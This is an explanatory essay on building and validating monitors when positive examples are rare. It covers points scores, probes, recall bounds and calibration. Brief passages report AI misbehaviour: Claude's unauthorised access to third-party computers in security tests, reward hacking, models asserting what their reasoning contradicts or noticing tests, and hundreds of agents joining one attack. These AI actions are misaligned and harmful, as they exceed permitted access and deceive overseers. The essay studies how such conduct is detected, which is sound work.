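# Transparent models or flexible monitors when labels are scarce and costly

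## Transparent models, flexible monitors and the ways labels run short

A monitor is a system that scores cases and flags those that may need human attention or intervention. Hospitals run monitors to find patients at risk of a seizure, factories run them to catch faulty parts, and AI companies run them over the transcripts of their own models. A case of what the monitor looks for is called a positive, or an event in clinical studies. Any other case is a negative, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are positive. People build most monitors by labeling past cases as positive or negative and fitting a model that turns the facts of a new case into a score.

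Suppose a monitor's builder has ten known positives and a few thousand negatives. The builder could use a transparent model, such as a checklist with a few points per item, where a person can read every step from input to score. Or the builder could use a flexible monitor, such as a neural network, which is a learned model with many adjustable parameters that a person can't read directly. A checklist leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, while a network can learn patterns nobody thought of but can also fit accidents of the ten cases. With either model, the same ten positives have to be used for both fitting and testing, and any figure based on so few is very uncertain. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained monitors for language models on as few as one to ten positives. For their main results, they held none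 back for tuning the settings, because a builder with so few positives couldn't spare any.

### Rare events, expert labels and late outcomes

Labels can be scarce because the event itself is rare. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real third-party computers during security tests. For the assessment, it searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access cut these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is roughly one incident per 120 million transcripts, and a larger labelling budget would not have produced more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's list from the same year, contains 24 cases from company publications and two that companies shared anonymously, in addition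 to cases from the evaluator's own tests. The evaluator could not rule out much more severe cases that companies had not reported or had not caught, so some apparent negatives may be positives that nobody has found.

A low base rate does not necessarily mean few positives, though. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) lists public manufacturing datasets. One from a Bosch production line has a base rate of 0.6% but contains 1,183,747 examples, of which about 7,100 are faulty. A Bosch machining dataset has a base rate of 4% but only 851 examples, of which about 34 are faulty. A model has far fewer faults to learn from in the machining data, even though the base rate is nearly seven times as high.

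Elsewhere, positives are plentiful but labels are expensive. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can reveal seizures that cause no convulsions. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes the work as laborious and costly, especially after hours. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a general neurologist reported on each of 670 recordings and an epilepsy specialist then reviewed every report. Labels can also be expensive in factories, where Wheat and colleagues point out that some tests need skilled labour or special equipment, and some destroy the part. In these settings, money can buy labels, and the builder can choose which cases to send to the expert.

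A label can also be cheap and certain but late. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* relates an EEG-based score to whether patients regained consciousness and whether they died in hospital, and nobody knows either on the day of the recording. A bearing that will fail in its third year may look like any other bearing in its first. By the time such labels arrive, the hospital may have changed its treatments or the factory may have changed its supplier. The cases the monitor meets in use then differ from those in its training data, which is called distribution shift. A label can also be late because an event is discovered long after it happens. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find the set of transcripts that contained it until August.

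The remedy for a shortage of labels depends on its cause. If labels require an expert, the builder can pay for more of the expert's time. If they arrive late, the builder can wait for them or predict something that shows sooner. Neither approach helps with an event that has hardly ever happened. In that case, builders usually create positive examples by damaging good parts on purpose or by setting up situations designed to elicit misbehavior from a language model. Wheat and colleagues warn that some defects are hard to replicate, and that artificial defects do not fully replace real ones as long as their distributions differ.

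### From a points score to a neural network

The simplest transparent model is the points score. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one that screens for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It gives 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if the index is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A diagnostic test is recommended if the total is above 1. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 24 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she would be recommended for the test. If she didn't have high blood pressure, her score would fall to −2, below the threshold. A doctor can calculate the score without a computer and immediately see what would change the result.

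A logistic regression also adds up weighted inputs, but its weights can be any numbers, and the sum s is converted to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). *Acute seizure risk in patients with encephalitis* (inflammation of the brain) fits a logistic regression to predict seizures in hospital. Each additional point on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how conscious a patient is, multiplies the odds of a seizure by 0.79. A patient who scores three points lower but is otherwise the same therefore has about twice the odds. The researchers then turned the regression into a points score for use on admission.

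Rounding the weights can lose information. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and a tail of smaller ones. Rounding leaves 5, 6 and a row of zeros, although the small weights together may matter a good deal. Newer methods search directly for the best whole-number points. One of them produced 2HELPS2B, a seizure score used in intensive care. It gives one point for earlier seizures and up to six for patterns in the EEG.

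An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Its form is log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, where each f is fitted to the data and can be nonlinear, and a person can plot each one separately. Rudin and colleagues show such a model for diabetes, in which one curve gives the contribution of the blood glucose level two hours into a glucose tolerance test.

Rule lists and decision trees test conditions instead of adding up points. In a rule list, the first rule that fits determines the prediction. For example, a list might flag a machine if its bearing is above 90 °C, otherwise flag it if it vibrates strongly and is more than five years old, and otherwise do nothing. A decision tree branches at every condition, so it might test age only for machines that run hot, and each case ends at one leaf with one prediction. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*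 (2026) contrasts this fixed order with the bedside score, whose items a nurse can check in any order. But lists and trees can express combinations that a plain points score cannot, such as a symptom that counts only in older patients. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), rules, scores, regressions and trees are all comprehensible only while they stay small.

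Flexible monitors do not have that limit on size. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, and might predict a pump's failure from fifty sensor readings. A neural network passes raw input, such as an EEG trace, through layers of weighted sums with anything from thousands to billions of weights. A concept bottleneck model has a readable middle stage. It first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. An example would be a network that recognised the EEG patterns of 2HELPS2B, with the points then added up according to the published score.

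An anomaly detector learns what normal cases look like and flags departures from them. One classical method scores a new part by its distance from the nearest parts in the training data. It needs no labelled faults, and it can in principle catch a fault nobody has seen before, if that fault looks unusual in the measurements.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model computes to predict the next word. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) writes the basic probe for deception as P = σ(w·h + b). This is logistic regression again, where h is the list of activations, w contains one weight per activation and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Tyagi and Heimersheim also use a probe that has no weights to fit. It averages the activations of the positives and negatives separately, then scores a new text by comparing how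 closely its activations match the direction of each average. Another of their probes first runs the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a few active features, many of which people can describe in words.

Probes are one example of a wider method, in which the builder trains only a small monitor on top of a pretrained representation (the numbers that a large network, already trained on other data, produces for an input). Most of the learning happens before the ten positives come in, which makes probes hard to classify as transparent or flexible. They are also in everyday use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

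### Recall, false alarms, AUC and calibration

A hypothetical monitor scores each of 1,000 cases 0, 1 or 2 and assigns a risk to each score. Twenty of the cases are positive, so the base rate is 2%.

| Score | Predicted risk | Positives | Negatives | Actual share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 4 | 796 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| 2 | 40% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| All | | 20 | 980 | 2% |

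If the monitor flags only cases with a score of 2, its recall, the share of positives it flags, is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of negatives it flags, is 40 out of 980, or about 4%. Flagging scores of 1 as well raises recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to about 19%. Even at the stricter setting, four flags in five are false, because negatives outnumber positives 49 to 1. Which setting is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Wheat and colleagues compare a food test that misses dangerous bacteria, which may put the consumer in hospital, with an inspection that misses a bubble in the paint.

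The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the builder sets the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, counting ties as half. The table holds 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. The positive scores higher in 14,176 of them and the two tie in 4,448, so the AUC is (14,176 + 2,224)/19,600, or about 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

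Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual risk. The invented monitor is well calibrated at scores of 0 and 1 but badly calibrated at 2, where it predicts 40% and only 20% of cases turn out positive. This error does not affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. In 2HELPS2B, a score of 1 corresponds to a risk of about 12%. Hsiao and colleagues counted convulsive seizures within 24 hours after 26 of 218 short EEGs with that score, which is also 12%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the original score predicts seizures that show up in a continuous EEG.

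### What "interpretable" can mean

People often favour transparent models because they find them interpretable, but the word has several meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished between being able to take in a whole model at once, being able to explain each of its parts, and understanding the algorithm that trains it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same division and finds that much of the literature still treats interpretability as a single property.

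For someone building a monitor, it is more useful to divide models slightly differently, by whether they have few free parameters, whether their inputs mean something to a person, and whether a person can check their output. Having few parameters limits how closely a model can fit chance patterns in ten positive examples. Meaningful inputs let a specialist object to a weight that makes no medical or mechanical sense. Checkable output lets a person catch individual errors, however the model works internally.

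A model can have one of these without the others. A linear probe has a form that fits on one line, but its inputs are thousands of unnamed activations, so a reader learns nothing from a large weight on one of them. Researchers look for other evidence of meaning instead. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a direction in the activations of language models that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. Its researchers judged what the direction meant partly from the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One of these was about computers that manufacturers design to be fast only in speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. This is decent but indirect evidence of meaning, and it does not rule out that the direction also responds to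 something unrelated. A simple form also does not guarantee few parameters. A linear probe has one weight per activation, which leaves thousands of weights to fit to ten positives, so training has to restrain them with a penalty on large values.

The difficulty with decision trees is instability. Each condition may be in plain words, yet the choice of conditions can depend on a single case. Suppose that, of ten faulty machines, seven run hot and six vibrate, and that each sign also appears in 40 of 990 healthy machines. The usual algorithm will test for heat first. If one faulty machine that ran hot without vibrating were replaced with one that vibrated without running hot, six would run hot and seven would vibrate. Vibration would then move to the top of the tree, and every branch below it might change. The usual tree-building methods work from the top down and, as Rudin and colleagues note,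 do not go back to repair a bad split. Deeper trees are less stable, because each split divides the ten faulty machines again and the lower branches soon depend on two or three of them. As Lipton observes, a deep tree is also hard to understand as a whole, even though any single case follows a short path through it.

Weights on familiar inputs can mislead too. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Familiar inputs can also be expensive. The items in 2HELPS2B are meaningful to a doctor because a trained reader has already interpreted the EEG, so using the score requires a trained reader for every new patient, even after all the training labels have been collected.

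Whether a person can check the output depends more on the task than on the model. Rudin and colleagues argue that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models wherever possible, but they think interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or correct the result afterwards, as with an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. Similarly, if a monitor flags a transcript in which an AI system broke into a computer, an investigator can check the flag by reading the transcript. But if a monitor gives a patient a 12% risk of a seizure tomorrow, nothing about the patient today shows whether that figure is right. In both cases, people don't normally look at what the monitor failed to flag, so checking outputs finds false alarms much more readily than misses.

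The right choice for a builder with ten positive examples depends partly on which models learn most from so few. Rudin and colleagues hold that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They expect most methods to do about equally well on tabular data, where each input is meaningful by itself, but grant neural networks an advantage on raw data such as images, sound and text. These claims are about machine learning in general and may not hold with ten positives. The choice also depends on which model a hospital or company can trust when it has too few test cases to measure recall precisely, and on whether reading the model can make up for some of the missing tests. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model allows its users to decide whether to trust it, but only experiments with people can show whether a nurse or investigator with a queue of flags makes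 better decisions when able to read the model.

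## What a handful of known cases can show about a monitor

A monitor that flags all ten positives kept out of its training has a measured recall of 100%, but a worse monitor could have had the same result by luck. If the true recall is r and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all ten is r^10, which is 35% for a recall of 90% and 11% for a recall of 80%. An exact two-sided 95% confidence interval excludes values of r for which this chance is below 2.5%. Its lower limit is therefore 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%, so a perfect score on ten cases is just compatible with a monitor that misses three positives in ten.

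The same method gives these lower limits for other numbers of positives:

| Positives tested | All caught | One missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 28% |
| 10 | 69% | 55% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% |
| 59 | 94% | 91% |
| 100 | 96% | 95% |

A builder who only wants to show that recall is at least 95% can put the whole 5% allowance for error on one side. If the monitor catches all n known positives, the condition is 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.95 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59. A single miss raises the number to 93. Without misses, a target of 90% requires 29 positives and a target of 99% requires 299. Even a monitor with a true recall of 99% catches all 59 only 55% of the time, so good monitors often fail such tests.

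Small tests are more useful for rejecting bad monitors than for confirming good ones. If a monitor catches two positives out of ten, the 95% interval for its recall has an upper limit of 56%, which may be low enough to reject it. AUC is hardly more certain than recall. By a common approximation, a measured AUC of 0.84 from ten positives and thousands of negatives has a 95% interval from about 0.69 to 0.99, because adding negatives doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only ten positives. These calculations don't depend on how the monitor works, so they apply equally to a checklist and a neural network.

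Evidence from outside the test can narrow the range. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible recall and updates it on the ten results. If it starts by treating every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the lower limit after ten catches is 72%, barely above 69%. A much higher limit requires starting probabilities that already favor high recall, based for example on the monitor's results at another hospital. That limit is only as reliable as the reasons for thinking those results carry over.

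### Zero events and the rule of three

A similar calculation applies to events that have not happened yet. If an event has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can exclude a rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. The rule also applies to a monitor's misses or false alarms. If a monitor misses none of 59 positives, the rule puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 3/59, or 5.1%, in line with the calculation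 above. With no misses in ten positives, the rule gives 30%, while the exact one-sided limit is 26%.

An upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance prescribes the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials, and the result can overstate how common they are. If a side effect that affects one patient in a million does not appear in a trial of 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1%.

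The opposite mistake is to treat a count of zero as evidence when there were no cases to count. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model's tools failed at random at set rates, with up to 50 trials in each cell. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that 50 trials contain no failure is 0.999^50, or 95%. All 90 cells at the three lowest rates contained no failures, and chance predicted about 88 such cells. The model had nothing to react to in these cells, so a curve through them would wrongly suggest that its reaction disappeared as failures became rarer.

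### Alarms at a base rate of 1 in 100,000

Some kinds of misbehaviour by language models are normally very rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used automated graders to label ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 responses, the graders found 322 in which the model presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise, 4.6 with extremist content, and 2.2 in which the reasoning mentioned being in a test. The lowest rates are uncertain, because a grader that wrongly flagged two responses in 100,000 could produce a similar figure even if there were no real cases.

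Take a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Ten million cases then contain 100 positives, of which the monitor flags 90. They also contain 9,999,900 negatives, of which it flags 99,999. Of the 100,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about one in 1,100. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

br/(br + (1 − b)f).

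Better recall hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught every positive, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes about 333,000 negatives with no false alarms. Negatives are usually plentiful, but some may be undiscovered positives.

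A second monitor can review the first one's alarms. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it passes on 81 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. One alarm in 13 is then real, but the pair's recall falls to 81%. The second monitor would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first.

These calculations also explain why results can look much better on a benchmark than in use. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. In one of their datasets, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. On such data, about nine in ten alarms from a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct. If only 1 in 100,000 transcripts were harmful, about one alarm in 11,000 would be correct.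 Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate and avoid the F1 score, which changes with the base rate because it combines recall with the share of alarms that are real.

### Finding enough positives for a test

At the same base rate, a builder who labels randomly chosen cases needs 59 × 100,000 = 5.9 million labels, on average, to find 59 positives. At one minute per label, that is about 98,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work for one person. To be 95% sure of finding 59, the builder would need about 7.2 million labels.

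Labelling only the flagged cases takes far fewer labels, since about 66,000 alarms contain 59 true positives. But flagged cases can't reveal positives that the monitor missed. Suppose the builder also labels 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases and finds no positives. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged cases could still be positive. In the example of ten million cases, that would mean 9,900 misses and 90 catches, so recall could be below 1%.

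Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their audit might miss it. They assumed that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. For the audit to have a 95% chance of finding them all, each kind had to occur in at least 0.003% of conversations, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, a sample of this size contains 20 examples on average, so chance variation is unlikely to bring the count below ten. They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

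One suggested remedy is to sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the uneven sampling. Builders can also combine a few expert labels with many machine labels. Both methods need some signal related to the positives, and they help least with a kind of positive that nobody suspects. A builder who creates positives artificially can reach 59 positives quickly, but the resulting limit applies only to recall on artificial cases.

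### Setting a threshold from normal cases

The examples so far assumed a 1% false-alarm rate, but a builder has to find a threshold that achieves it. For an anomaly detector, the builder may have only normal cases to work with. Suppose the builder sets aside k normal cases for calibration, scores them, and then scores a new normal case. If the new case differs from the others only in coming last, its score is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the highest.

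The strictest rule the ranking allows is to flag a case only if it scores above all k calibration cases. Its false-alarm rate is 1/(k + 1), which is 1% or less only if k is at least 99. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. A builder with fewer than 99 cases could set the threshold above the highest score, but would have to assume how often normal cases score very high to know how far above is enough.

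Even 99 normal cases guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% only on average over the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. For any one set, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99^99, or 37%. To be 95% confident that the threshold in use meets the 1% limit, the builder needs 299 normal cases, the same number as for showing 99% recall.

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, studied this problem in factory inspection, with only one to eight normal images of each product. Their detector uses a pretrained representation to compare small patches of a new image with those normal images. The lowest false-alarm rate that a ranking can guarantee is 20% with four images and 11% with eight. When Thai and Nguyen set the target rate at 10%, 5% or 1%, the detector never raised an alarm, so it had no false alarms but also caught no defects.

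At a requested false-alarm rate of 20%, the detector did raise alarms, but the guarantee failed when the images changed. Thai and Nguyen calibrated on clean images and tested on images with added noise, blur, altered brightness or compression, so the new cases differed from the calibration cases in more than their order. With four calibration images, the false-alarm rate on noisy images reached 34% in MVTec, a public collection with 15 kinds of object and surface, and exceeded 20% for nine of those kinds. In VisA, another collection, the rate stayed between 13% and 15% under all four changes. The effect of such a shift therefore varies a lot between datasets, and a builder can't predict it from the number of calibration cases.

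### Images, categories and episodes

A factory with eight images of a new part could borrow normal images of other parts. Thai and Nguyen had between 72 and 191 such images for checking each threshold, but they came from only three or four product categories. More images of the same bottle show how pictures of that bottle vary, but not how bottles differ from cables. If the guarantee has to cover a new category, the relevant sample size is the number of categories.

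The minimum number of categories follows from a worst case in which a share a of all categories always set off false alarms and the others never do. The average false-alarm rate on a new category is then a, but the chance that n randomly chosen categories include none of the bad ones is (1 − a)^n. For 95% confidence this chance must be at most 5%, so even a test without any false alarms needs at least 14 categories to show that the average rate is no more than 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. The 59 matches the recall test, which uses the same equation with missed positives in place of bad categories. The method that Thai and Nguyen used needs at least 60, 240 and 958 categories for the same limits.

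The procedure could not have produced a usable threshold from three or four categories. In all 960 configurations that Thai and Nguyen tried, it fell back on a threshold that never raises an alarm. All 960 failed because of the same shortage of categories, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Dividing the data differently would have left at most 13 categories for the check, which is still too few. When Thai and Nguyen counted images instead, they got usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, but the guarantees for those thresholds cover only new images from the same mix of familiar products. They accept that a model of how categories vary could work with fewer categories, if separate evidence supports the model.

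Recall has the same problem when many positives come from one episode. Suppose a seizure monitor is tested on 30 positive moments from each of ten patients, and it misses all 30 from one patient. Its recall over moments is 90%, and treating the 300 moments as independent gives an interval from about 86% to 93%. If we count patients instead, the monitor caught nine out of ten, and the lower limit falls to 55%, which is the more relevant figure for the next patient.

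Cases within an episode are usually similar but not identical. If n moments fall into groups of m, and results in the same group have correlation c, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent cases as n/(1 + (m − 1)c). With 300 moments in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is about 12. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a single attack in July 2026. Flagged transcripts from all of them would be much closer to one independent positive than to 700.

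Dependence between examples can also undermine the split between training and test data. If moments from the same seizure appear in both, a flexible monitor can do well on the test by recognising that patient's EEG. The builder has to keep all the data from each patient or incident in the same set, which often reveals how few patients or incidents there are.

### How many cases clinical guidance asks for

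Medical statisticians have studied these questions mainly for external validation, the testing of a finished model on new patients. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. They concluded that a validation needs at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. The number needed to train a model is a separate question, traditionally judged by events per variable, which is the number of positives divided by the number of candidate predictors.

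Current guidance treats 100 or 200 events as only a starting point. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise researchers to decide how precise each result must be and calculate the sample size from that. Their example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate. About 43% of these patients do. Estimating the model's AUC to within about 0.05 takes 347 patients, 149 of them with events. Estimating its calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949 patients, 408 of them with events. The slope is 1 if predicted risks are spread as widely as actual risks, and below 1 if the predictions are too extreme.

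Riley and colleagues also took a model whose predicted risks were exactly right and simulated 100 validations of it, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom had events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the samples. A hospital that ran one such study could easily reject a good model or accept a bad one.

As events get rarer, the number of patients needed to validate a model grows much faster than the number of events needed. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* reports that validating a model that predicts fainting requires about 8,000 people, including at least 400 events, to estimate the calibration slope to within 0.1. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, finding 400 events by random sampling would take 40 million cases. A monitor that only flags cases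 can do without a precise slope, but one that gives a doctor a risk of 12% needs good calibration, which is the property that takes the most cases to check.

Validation studies often fall short of even the older rule. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* describes a validation on 140 patients, the number available in an existing registry. Ninety had another fracture, which the researchers judged close enough to 100 for sufficient precision. But the rule, as Riley and colleagues state it, also sets a minimum of 100 patients without the event, and this study had 50.

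A hospital that adjusts a model using a small sample can make it worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and recalibrated models on local samples. For models developed on 500 patients, recalibrating on 100 local patients made the predictions worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, or about ten events in the local sample, the average error in predicted risk rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. On real data, recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected the errors that arose when a model was moved to a population with a different event rate.

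### Dividing ten positives between training and testing

Scarcity therefore limits testing as well as training. If the builder trains on five positives and tests on the other five, a perfect result shows only that recall is above 48%. Cross-validation uses all ten positives for both training and testing. It trains the monitor ten times, each time leaving out a different positive and testing on that one. But this tests ten slightly different monitors, and the result still comes from ten cases.

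If a model needs no positives for fitting, all ten can be used to test it. This is true of a checklist that a specialist writes from general knowledge, or an anomaly detector that learns from normal cases alone. The advantage disappears if the builder then adjusts the checklist until it catches all ten. Trying many versions has a similar effect. A monitor with a true recall of 70% has a 3% chance of catching all ten, but among 20 such monitors with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one does is 44%. Flexible monitors usually have more settings to try, so their builders have to be more careful about this.

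Ten positives are also too few to show which of two monitors is better, unless the difference is very large. Suppose a neural network catches all ten and a points score catches eight. Only the two cases on which they disagree help to compare them, and if the monitors were equally good, both cases would favour the same monitor half the time. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires at least six disagreements, all favouring the same monitor. If the neural network caught all ten, the points score could therefore catch no more than four. Most realistic differences are smaller than that, so a builder usually has to choose without a test that can tell the monitors apart.

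## Whether reading a model can stand in for testing it

A builder who can't test which of several monitors is best can still look at what each one relies on. Suppose a factory records 1,000 yes-or-no signs for every machine, and each sign is present in 30% of healthy machines. One sign, overheating, predicts failure and is present in 70% of machines that are about to fail. The other 999 have nothing to do with failure, so they are present in 30% of failing machines too. If the builder knows of ten failures, an irrelevant sign has a 1.1% chance of being present in at least seven of them. About eleven irrelevant signs will therefore appear to have a recall of at least 70%, which is overheating's true recall. In use, their recall will be 30%, no better than flagging 30% of machines at random.

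With 100 known failures, practically no irrelevant sign would fit the data so well. With ten, about a dozen signs fit equally well, and the builder has no failures left over to test them on. But an engineer who reads the list can keep overheating and cross out the colour of the casing, using knowledge of machines that isn't in the data. The general argument for inspection is that when there are few positives, many models fit equally well, some of them will fail in use, and tests can't show which, so someone has to look inside them. Inspection works only if a readable model can be good enough to use and the inspector can tell a false rule from a true one that looks odd.

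### Why a simple model may be among the best

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a reason to expect that some accurate models will be simple enough for people to read. For a dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin, say one percentage point, of the lowest error. If the set is large and its models differ from one another, it probably includes a simple one.

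Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't fully determine, such as whether a person falls ill within a year. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%, and chance then flips 20% of the labels. An error rate of L becomes 0.6L + 0.2, so the models are wrong in 26% and 29% of cases, and the gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three. The variance of the better model's errors, L(1 − L), rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so a sample of the same size measures its error rate less precisely. With noisy labels, complex models fit chance patterns in the training data and do badly in cross-validation, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.

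Simpler model classes contain a larger share of good models. Each extra level of a decision tree creates many more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues calculated the share for trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. An analyst who has moved to a simpler class therefore has many good models to choose from, and may find one that is simpler still. Semenova and colleagues also flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to larger sets of good models comes mostly from experiments, not tight theoretical bounds.

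*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds the condition that simple functions must be able to approximate the complex ones. This is much harder for images than for tables. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions the contrasting case of labels that a complicated function determines without noise.

Semenova and colleagues count every classification error equally, which is a further problem when positives are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong in only 2% of cases. If the best monitor is wrong in 1%, a Rashomon set with a margin of one percentage point includes the silent monitor, which is also the simplest possible. The argument is useful for rare events only if its error measure counts a miss as much worse than a false alarm.

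Scarcity also differs from noise. With only ten positives, many models look good, including bad ones such as the eleven irrelevant signs, so a simple model that fits the data may still be useless. Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, say that trees and rules learned from small datasets are usually inaccurate. They took 100 or 400 examples from each of 30 datasets, trained a tree ensemble on them, and used it to label artificial examples. They then fitted a small readable model to both the real and artificial examples. Most established ways of generating artificial examples did not help on average, but some newer ones did. In those cases, the usual algorithm had missed a better small model when it was fitted to the original data alone.

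### Equally good models that fail differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether models with equal test results behave alike under new conditions. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In one experiment, they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers that started the final stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera did not easily explain this. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different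 calibration on the new one.

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers in the same way. On the standard test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A builder who picked the best of the fifty on the standard test would have learned almost nothing about which one was most accurate on pixelated images.

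Choosing a simple model doesn't prevent this. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants belong to groups that nearly always occur together, and each score used a different representative of each group. The scores performed similarly on British test subjects but varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between performance on the two sets of subjects was only 0.135. Every score was a plain weighted sum, but to tell from the weights which scores would work on other backgrounds, a reader would have had to know which variants actually affect eye pressure.

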